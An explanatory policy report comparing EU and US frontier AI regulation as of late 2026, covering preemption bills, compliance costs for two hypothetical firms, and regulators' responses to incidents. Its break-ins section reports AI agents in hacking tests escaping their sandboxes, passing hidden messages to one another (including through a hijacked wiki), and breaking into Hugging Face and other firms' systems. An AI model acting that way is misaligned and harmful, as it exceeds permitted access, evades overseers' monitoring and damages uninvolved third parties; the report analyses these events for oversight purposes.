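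Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. The bill applies the ban to "new substantive obligations" but doesn't define "new", so a court might have to decide whether the ban covers laws already in force, whatever the sponsors intended.

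States could still pass laws to protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. They could also enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, so negligence suits should remain available. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, because it falls outside the three areas. That could matter because Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

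### The Senate talks and the SAFE AI Act

Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill would impose a duty of care, create a power to block unsafe models, and preempt state laws. Stan, citing a Reuters report from September, adds that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court.

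The duty of care would be an open standard, like the AI Act's main duties for frontier models. The power to block a release goes further than anything in the AI Act's normal procedure. It also differs from the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which require an imminent danger. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

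A third proposal would let states go further than federal law. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, whose party has mostly supported preemption, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

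### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

| Proposal | Stage | State frontier laws | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; sponsors revised it on 19 November | Replaced | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Senate negotiations | Terms under discussion | Replaced | Yes, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline; sponsors still taking comments on the text | Kept as additions to a federal minimum | Yes, in an emergency |

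The House and Senate efforts both took longer than their supporters had hoped. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, wanted a committee vote in September and new rules on containing models during tests. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill in committee that month. In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within days, but the negotiators had not published a text by 14 September.

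Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Thune and Cruz will also lose the positions that let them decide which bills the Senate considers.

The new majority cannot pass a law alone. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Londono hopes this will produce a light-touch law.

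Trump's veto power makes preemption a bargaining chip. His administration has wanted to remove state AI laws since at least December 2025, so a bill that removes them gives him a reason to accept federal duties he might otherwise reject. A bill like the SAFE AI Act, which adds federal duties and keeps the state laws, offers him much less. If neither side gives way, the state laws stay, and New York's takes effect on 1 January.

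### Should states be able to go further?

Supporters of a single standard point out that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government) that the risks of AI don't stop at state lines. A Lawfare commentary argues that developing AI is a national matter, while using it is often a local one. A school district can decide when teachers may use a chatbot without affecting anyone outside the district. But if California dictates how OpenAI tests a model, that affects users in Texas, who have no vote in California.

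Supporters also warn about the cost of complying with many different state laws. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasted its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The patchwork of frontier safety laws is still small. California and New York use the same thresholds and ask for similar documents, and a company can satisfy both incident deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The worry is more convincing as a prediction, since a dozen more states could each add their own audit or testing rules.

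The best reason for federal control may be expertise. The NSA and CAISI can use classified intelligence to test whether a model could break into a power grid. No state office can match that, and neither California nor New York tries to. This supports giving the federal government new powers, but it doesn't show that states should have to stop requiring companies to publish safety frameworks.

Those who want states to keep their powers reply that Congress is slow. Carson pointed out that state legislators had acted as a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. States can also try out ideas that Congress later adopts. Trahan's office, for example, credited state laws for the federal draft's rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers. A permanent ban on new state duties would end these experiments in the areas it covers. If the federal rules went out of date, only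 Congress or the Commerce Department could fix them.

State enforcement matters for a similar reason, since an administration that dislikes a law can neglect it. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law, so a company could not rely on a friendly Justice Department to avoid enforcement. But the attorneys general could enforce only the duties Congress had chosen.

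The sides might agree more easily on timing. Some experts whose reactions appear on Capitol Releases wanted state laws to stand until federal replacements were ready. Under the July text, large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange an audit, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. The ban on state rules had no matching delay, so California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement up to a year before the federal one began. Frontier developers would probably release several new generations of models in that time.

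## One model release under both systems, and what compliance costs

Suppose two companies each plan to release a new model in 2027, after New York's law has taken effect. Firm A has $20 billion in annual turnover and trains its model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Firm B has $100 million in annual turnover and uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both sell to customers in the EU and across the United States.

Firm A exceeds the compute and revenue thresholds in every law. Firm B's model uses five times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but only half the amount that would bring Firm B under the California and New York laws.

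### Firm A's release

Firm A approves its training plan on 1 March and wants to release the model on 1 October. It already knows that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it follows the Code of Practice, it needs a safety framework within four weeks of notifying, so by 12 April at the latest. During training, Firm A runs quick automated tests at points it has chosen, such as each time the compute used so far doubles.

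New York requires a filing even earlier if Firm A does any of this work in the state. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's main owners and three contact people, and the company pays a share of the state office's running costs. The filing is closer to a company registration than a licence application because it contains nothing about whether the model is safe.

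Both states also expect Firm A's published framework to cover the risks of using the model internally, such as the model getting around the company's monitoring while its own engineers are using it.

On the federal side, Firm A can ask the NSA whether its model meets the classified threshold for hacking ability. Suppose it does, and Firm A wants to give its trusted partners the model on 17 September, two weeks before the public release. The government's 30 days of access could then start on 18 August. Levi and colleagues advise developers to build this period into their schedules. Although the federal scheme is voluntary, it is the step most likely to move Firm A's release date. Under the EU and state laws, the company can release the model as soon as it has finished its own assessments and submitted or published the documents.

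On release day, the AI Office receives the model report, including at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets a transparency report that summarizes the catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required reports as identical. A system card, which most developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains the required information.

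After release, Firm A sends both states a quarterly summary of any risk assessments of its internal use, and updates its report to the AI Office at least every six months. If it lost control of the model and someone died, it would have 72 hours to tell New York, 10 days to tell the AI Office and 15 days to tell California.

### Firm B's release

Firm B has the same EU timetable as Firm A, but it can use its notification to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. It has a good case, since several models had passed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold to cover less advanced models. In a statement at the top of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the text for about 5 to 15 providers and cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the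 threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a fast way to contest it.

Firm B still has to prepare, because the duties apply until the Commission accepts its argument. It probably counts as a small mid-cap company, a category the EU uses for firms with fewer than 750 staff and up to €150 million in turnover. If so, the Code lets it write a less detailed model report and put one board member in charge of overseeing risk instead of a committee. It still has to assess the same four risks.

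California and New York require nothing from Firm B at this stage. That could change after more training, because both states count compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as from the original run. Another 6 × 10^25 FLOP would take the model to 1.1 × 10^26. Firm B would then have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short notice with each model, covering basics such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. However, the penalty section of California's law applies only to large developers (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026), and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes New York's enforcement provisions similarly. Firm B would therefore face no fine under either law for ignoring these duties.

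The federal test measures hacking ability, so Firm B's size makes no difference. If its model were unusually good at breaking into computers, Firm B could fall under the NSA's scheme even though it is too small for California's law.

| Firm and system | Before training ends | At release | Afterwards | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, EU | Notify the Commission; adopt a framework; run tests during training | Finish the full risk assessment; send the model report; publish the training-data summary | Report incidents in 2 to 15 days; update the model report every six months | $600 million |
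| A, California | Publish a framework | Publish a transparency report | Report incidents in 15 days; send summaries of internal-use risks | $1 million per violation |
| A, New York | File a disclosure statement; pay a share of costs; publish a framework | Publish the same report | Report incidents in 72 hours; send the same summaries; renew the statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
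| A, federal | May ask the NSA for a decision | May give officials up to 30 days' access before partners | No standing duty | None |
| B, EU | As for A, unless the Commission accepts that the model is not at the frontier | As for A, with a shorter report | As for A | €15 million |
| B, California and New York | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| B, federal | As for A | As for A | No standing duty | None |

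### What the penalties amount to

The EU's maximum fine for Firm A is 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. For Firm B, 3% would be $3 million, so the €15 million limit in the European Commission's *Article 101* applies instead. If a euro is worth $1.15, that is about $17 million, or 17% of Firm B's turnover. The Act has a lower limit for small companies, but Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, a law firm's copy of the Act from before the AI Omnibus, ties it to fines under Article 99, which does not cover model providers. The Commission has to set fines in proportion to the offence, so it would probably not fine Firm B the maximum. Still, the smaller company's maximum fine is much larger relative to its size.

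The state fines are tiny for Firm A, which earns $1 million in less than half an hour. The legislature cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The attorney general would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the EU's figure.

If export controls like those on Anthropic's models in June 2026 took all of Firm A's products offline for 18 days, the firm would lose almost $1 billion in revenue, well over the maximum EU fine. The Commission can also take a model off the European market, but it has a published procedure for doing so.

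### The dispute over €31 billion

The first argument about the AI Act's cost was about high-risk systems. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company that had taken none of the required precautions would spend €29,277 to make a €170,000 AI system meet the draft's requirements, or about 17% of the system's value. Human oversight and testing for accuracy and robustness made up almost two-thirds of that cost. A company without a quality management system would also have to create one, at a cost of up to about €330,000.

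The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank sceptical of the Act, applied the 17% to forecasts of AI spending in Europe. It concluded that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The CEPS researchers objected that their figure applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be 5% to 15% of AI systems, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

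The objection is strong. If a tenth of AI spending went on high-risk systems, the same method would give about €3 billion, and less after subtracting the precautions that companies already took. But the think tank was right that the burden could be heavy for individual firms. A start-up with one high-risk product might pay more to set up a quality management system than it had spent on the product. Nobody can compare either estimate with actual costs, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Neither estimate covers frontier models, which the 2021 draft left out.

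### What the frontier duties cost

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for frontier models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that signed the November 2026 open letter asking for stronger enforcement. It was based on the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version under negotiation at the time. The researchers assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three months on San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 of documentation and quality management. They added a third to the staff time for every tenfold increase in compute.

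| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society concluded that the costs were negligible and that lawmakers could safely impose stricter rules. The percentages in the table are probably too low, because the investment figures include the full cost of buying chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. If a training run costs €50 million, in line with the Commission's estimate for 10^25 FLOP, €1 million in compliance costs is 2% of that, about five times the share in the table.

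The estimate of compliance costs is probably too low as well, because the Code of Practice appeared two years later and covers more, including ten years of record-keeping and protection against theft. The Code describes outside attackers who do not work for a government as a team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Defending against such a team could easily cost more than all the paperwork. But a developer would pay for much of that defense anyway, to keep competitors and criminals from copying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

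There are few cost estimates for SB 53 or mandatory audits, and all such figures deserve caution. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author tried asking chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that other US rules would require.

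For Firm A, the added cost of SB 53 is probably small. Legislators wrote in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. New York adds little beyond its filing, its fee and a faster incident process. Davis Polk advises companies to reuse their California work for New York.

Illinois's audit is a new expense. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue will need one every year, according to *Illinois Signed America's Toughest AI Safety Law* (Thrift, 2026). Frontier safety audits have no established market price, but financial audits give a rough idea. The largest listed American companies pay their auditors more than $10 million a year on average, and $10 million would be 0.05% of Firm A's turnover. A safety audit should be cheaper because its subject is narrower, but very few people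 are qualified to do one, which could raise the price.

### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

The cost of the training run is easier to estimate. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. Firm A's run would then take about 208 million chip-hours, and Firm B's about 35 million. At a rental price of $2 an hour, Firm A would spend about $420 million and Firm B about $70 million, not counting staff and failed experiments.

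Suppose that following the Code costs $5 million per release, about three times The Future Society's figure for the largest models it considered. That is 1.2% of the cost of Firm A's training run and 7% of Firm B's. The gap is much wider as a share of turnover, with the $5 million equal to 0.025% of Firm A's and 5% of Firm B's.

Compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. Firm B has to run much the same tests as Firm A, and they take about as long whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Firm A can also reuse one framework for all its releases, while Firm B may have only one model. Even if the Code's relief for smaller companies halved Firm B's costs, Firm B would still pay 2.5% of its turnover, a hundred times Firm A's share.

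California and New York avoid this through their revenue threshold. The EU relies on the Commission to excuse companies like Firm B one at a time. A prompt decision would spare Firm B most of the $5 million, but if it came after the release, the company would already have spent the money.

For Firm A, delay matters more than staff costs. If its new model raises turnover by 10%, each day of delay costs about $5.5 million in revenue, slightly more than the assumed cost of complying with the Code. A law that cost almost nothing in salaries could therefore still be expensive if it delayed a release by a few weeks.

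### The Brussels effect

Firm A would save money if it could prepare one set of documents and safeguards for every market. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for what happens when companies apply EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than running two versions of their business. Her theory predicts this only when a company can't easily split its product by region.

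A frontier model is only partly like that. Firm A trains the model once and stores one set of weights, so any protection against theft covers customers everywhere. Similarly, if it leaves copyrighted works out of training because their European owners have reserved their rights, the model American users get is also trained without them. But Firm A can easily vary its reports, terms of service and release dates by region. The theory therefore predicts global effects on training and security and much weaker effects on everything else.

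CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested when the Code came out in July 2025 that its safety chapter might shape expectations for frontier AI around the world. The timing of companies' own frameworks gives this only modest support. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The OpenAI and Anthropic versions it lists date from April and May 2025, before the Code came out, and all five frameworks are older than SB 53. Meta has a framework even though it refused to sign the Code. Several of these companies had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, which probably explains the frameworks better than either law does. The institute also lists the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but no framework for any of them.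 People in Europe use their models too, so the EU's rules had not led these companies to produce frameworks by November 2025, though the AI Office could not yet fine anyone.

The contents of the frameworks are a better sign of European influence. In September 2025, two months after the Code listed harmful manipulation as one of its four risks, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework. Google had signed the Code, and neither California's nor New York's definition of catastrophic risk mentions manipulation. OpenAI also signed, but it had dropped persuasion from its main list of tracked risks in April 2025. It can still assess manipulation in its reports to the AI Office without changing its public framework.

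California has probably had more influence than Brussels on what the public can read about the risks of new models. Under the Code, companies publish summaries only as far as necessary to deal with systemic risks, while SB 53 requires a public report with every new model. Someone in Paris who wants to know how Firm A judged the danger of its model will therefore probably read the report Firm A published to comply with SB 53.

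Developers can write one document that covers most of the duties under both systems. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, drew up a sample framework that uses the Code's terms, such as estimates of when a company will reach its next risk tier, and includes reports on the risks of internal use, like those SB 53 requires. Anthropic instead published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary standard. This limits what Anthropic legally promises, which makes sense because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

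The authorities have done little to encourage a single set of reports. California and New York can accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule, but neither state's law has a similar provision for reports to the AI Office. Firm A would therefore have to report the same incident separately to Brussels, Sacramento and New York.

Companies can also withhold products from Europe. Some have released products there later than elsewhere, and Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can process images did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use them. Meta complained mainly about data protection law at the time, but a developer could respond to the AI Act in the same way.

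## The AI break-ins of summer 2026 as a test of both systems

In the summer of 2026, both systems had to respond to the same events. While American companies were testing how well their models could hack, some of the models reached the internet and broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported cases.

### What happened

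OpenAI's case came first and is the best documented. In July the company was testing several models on very hard hacking problems. To measure their full ability, it ran them without many of the safeguards used in its public products. It had also cut the test environment off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test problems. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family of models OpenAI had released on 9 July, played a smaller part.

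The intruders were agents, copies of a model that each work on a separate task. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They had found a way to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the answers that OpenAI's grading software required, but believed it would also check how they had found them.

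OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack earlier. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents caused an outage. The managers who dealt with it did not know about the messages, so they repaired the system and resumed testing. Within days the agents were inside Hugging Face, whose staff detected the intrusion and stopped it. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the attack had come from its own tests, and announced this the next day.

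Anthropic said on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked into three companies. It later explained that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet when they were expecting a simulation. Meta reported a similar break-in in August. Google confirmed one by its Gemini models in September, according to The Indian Express.

Outside researchers uncovered another OpenAI case around the start of September. In the spring, agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts.

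### Did the AI Act require a report?

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were involved, so the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have run out on 25 July.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He calls this a structural gap, since the most demanding tests of a model's abilities happen before release.

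That argument is good for the research model but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already released Sol's model family when Sol agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so the exemption for testing before release may not cover those agents. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is hard to say whether a test counts as real-world testing once the model escapes.

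The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty." He thought the Act would need updating if the exemption covers escaped models.

The Commission may not need to win the argument about reporting, because Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that arise while they develop a model. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably answer that the research exemption covers that duty too.

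### How Brussels learned, and what it did

Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a corporate blog post (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before announcing them (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

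Both accounts can be true, because a company can brief the Commission without anyone telling Parliament. The officials did not say how much notice they received. If OpenAI briefed them soon after it identified its own models, it would have met the five-day deadline, provided that an informal briefing counts as a report. Either way, the Commission depended on the companies for the information.

On 21 July the AI Office could ask questions but could not compel answers, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 12 days later. Soares (2026) reported on 30 July, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, described Europe's response up to then as silence.

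The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, asking developers whether they ran their models in environments the models could not escape, according to Constantin. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received these requests, because the Commission skipped some companies it was already talking to.

Requests about the incidents themselves came later. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news report, covered them on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement.

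In November the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk lists the questions:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested

The first two questions are basic. Four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was apparently still unsure how many break-ins had occurred or whether any victims were European. By 6 December it had not opened a formal investigation.

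The Commission has publicly confirmed only one formal incident report, which concerns the wiki case. It said on 7 September that OpenAI had filed the report, but would not give the filing date. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters most under a duty to report "without undue delay". It adds that the Code sets no obvious deadline for incidents in which a model behaves in unintended ways but does no measurable harm.

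### California had a deadline that did not apply

If SB 53's reporting rule had covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

The main reason is probably that nobody was hurt. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that agents secretly passing messages to one another during a hacking test met those conditions, but the state evidently did not think so.

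California's attorney general could still seek penalties if OpenAI had not followed its own published framework, which must cover internal use. A breach of the framework might be easier to prove than a failure to report, because OpenAI has admitted it did not run its usual monitoring on these tests.

OpenAI itself cited the July breach when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Goryachev. In September Governor Newsom signed two further laws on independent assessors and AI auditors. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the assessors will examine new frontier models released on the market. If so, they would also miss an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

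### The federal response

Hugging Face, the victim, told federal law enforcement about the attack before any other federal officials knew of it. The company had reported the intrusion by 16 July, before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were involved. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after the FBI had been informed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). No general federal rule required OpenAI to tell anyone.

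Breaking into computers is a crime, but the main federal law against it requires intent, and no person at OpenAI had directed the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. Hugging Face could bring a civil claim without proving intent by arguing that OpenAI had been careless in containing a model it knew could hack. Hugging Face also knows who attacked it and what the agents did, so it avoids the difficulty of tracing harm to a model. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over the breach.

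The White House said it was monitoring the incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. It did not publicly use export controls, although it had used them in June to force Anthropic to take two models offline. An order against the research model would have achieved little, because the model was not on sale and OpenAI had already restricted access to it. Officials could still have tried to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, but they did not.

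The voluntary testing framework, which agencies presented to companies on 4 August, would probably not have prevented the breach either, because it covers models that are nearly ready for release. The AI Act has the same weakness, since both concentrate on a model's release and these models did their damage before that.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in mid-September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Two weeks later he signed the accord in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord is the closest thing to a general federal response, but it does not require the companies to report future break-ins.

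### What changed in Congress

Members of Congress quickly sent OpenAI questions. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the company on 31 July about how strictly it secured and monitored its test environments. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sent Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October and announced plans for a Senate subcommittee investigation. He called the test "reckless". Companies do not have to answer such letters, though a Senate committee can issue a subpoena.

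The break-ins also influenced proposals for new laws. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, already had a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for risks such as loss of control. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, urged support for his bill to require a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Another House member wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models during tests. If that bill had been law, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the Hugging Face breach, even though nobody was hurt.

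It is hard to tell how much of this the break-ins caused. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had released their first draft in June. People close to the Senate negotiations told Semafor that the main motive for that bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction. Neither chamber had passed a frontier AI bill by early December. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that companies could "self-police".

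### Speed, information and consequences

| | EU | US federal government | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials learned of the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI told the Commission before its announcement, officials say | Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement by 16 July | No report required |
| First known compulsory questions to OpenAI about its break-ins | By 9 October | None made public | None made public |
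| Fine or order by 6 December | None made public | None made public | None made public |

American officials heard first, but only because the victim called them. American legislators also asked the first detailed public questions, ten days after OpenAI's announcement. The Commission took much longer to ask its questions, but they are the only ones in the table backed by the threat of a fine.

Most public information about the break-ins came from the companies. OpenAI admitted in its August report that it had ignored early signs. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour. The Commission's November questions suggest that the voluntary reports left out information a regulator needs. The Commission has not published the answers it received, so it may know more than the public.

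OpenAI imposed the most serious consequences so far on itself, without an order from any authority. It paused part of its training, locked away the research model and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Supporters of the American approach can point out that the public learned a great deal without a binding reporting duty. OpenAI went public within a day of identifying its own models, before the EU could compel it to say anything, and Anthropic followed nine days later. Strict reporting rules could also make reports less candid, because a company that fears a fine may let its lawyers write them. The Commission tries to reduce this fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

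But the Hugging Face case is weak evidence for this view. Hugging Face had already published its account and called the police, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. In the wiki case, where no victim had complained, OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident for weeks and said nothing until outsiders found it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, because nothing suggests that its victims had gone public first.

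A reporting duty also could not have made OpenAI's managers report in May what only one of their teams had noticed. A duty to monitor tests would have helped more. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. Küsters also doubts that staff could pick out a real warning among millions of records of model activity.

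### How much the EU's late start explains

The Commission had no power to compel or fine anyone in July, which is a fair defence of its slow start. A fine for the Hugging Face breach is unlikely to be simple, both for that reason and because the breach happened during the period when the AI Office had promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith.

The defence does not explain the delay after 2 August, when the Commission's powers began. The requests about the break-ins became public only 68 days later. Some of that delay was reasonable, because OpenAI's full report appeared on 26 August and the AI Office had to read it before deciding what was missing. But the AI Office did not need the report to ask how many European organisations the models had attacked.

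Others blame the limits of the AI Office's powers. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, wrongly told MLex that the AI Office can only issue fines and cannot restrict models. Article 93 allows it to restrict or recall them. But withdrawing a model from the market has no effect on one that was never for sale. To deal with such a model, the AI Office would have to order changes to how the company develops and tests models, which again depends on the scope of the research exemption.

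### The limits of a few cases

OpenAI and Anthropic were subject to both systems, so these incidents cannot show how either company would have behaved under only one. OpenAI may have been frank in July partly because the EU could start imposing fines 12 days later, or because it wanted goodwill in Washington, where Altman went the following week to promote its latest model. The incidents also cannot show how many break-ins the rules prevented. The EU's duties had applied to OpenAI for almost a year without preventing its break-in, but nobody had enforced them, and they may have helped the company avoid other accidents.

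The known cases are also a biased sample because they include only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. A company that hides its incidents well looks safer than one that reports them. Küsters suggests borrowing from aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial flights. A similar system for AI would make the record more complete, but someone would still have to notice the incidents.

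None of these break-ins killed anyone or caused lasting damage on a large scale, so they did not test the provisions written for catastrophes, such as California's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to people or the Code's two-day deadline for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

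## What regulation does to investment and new products

Estimates of compliance costs measure what companies spend to follow a law when they still release their models. They leave out start-ups that never form and products that reach customers late or not at all. Those losses are harder to measure because that requires estimating what would have happened without the law.

No study has isolated the AI Act's effect on investment or new products. The Commission has been able to enforce the frontier duties only since August 2026, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Act also covers all 27 member states, so researchers cannot compare EU countries with and without it. A few early studies cover Europe's AI market, and better ones cover older laws.

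### Models that arrive late in Europe

The best data on releases come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It tracks 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Those shares are about 41 and 26 models, so the study's total of 68 cases apparently counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places.

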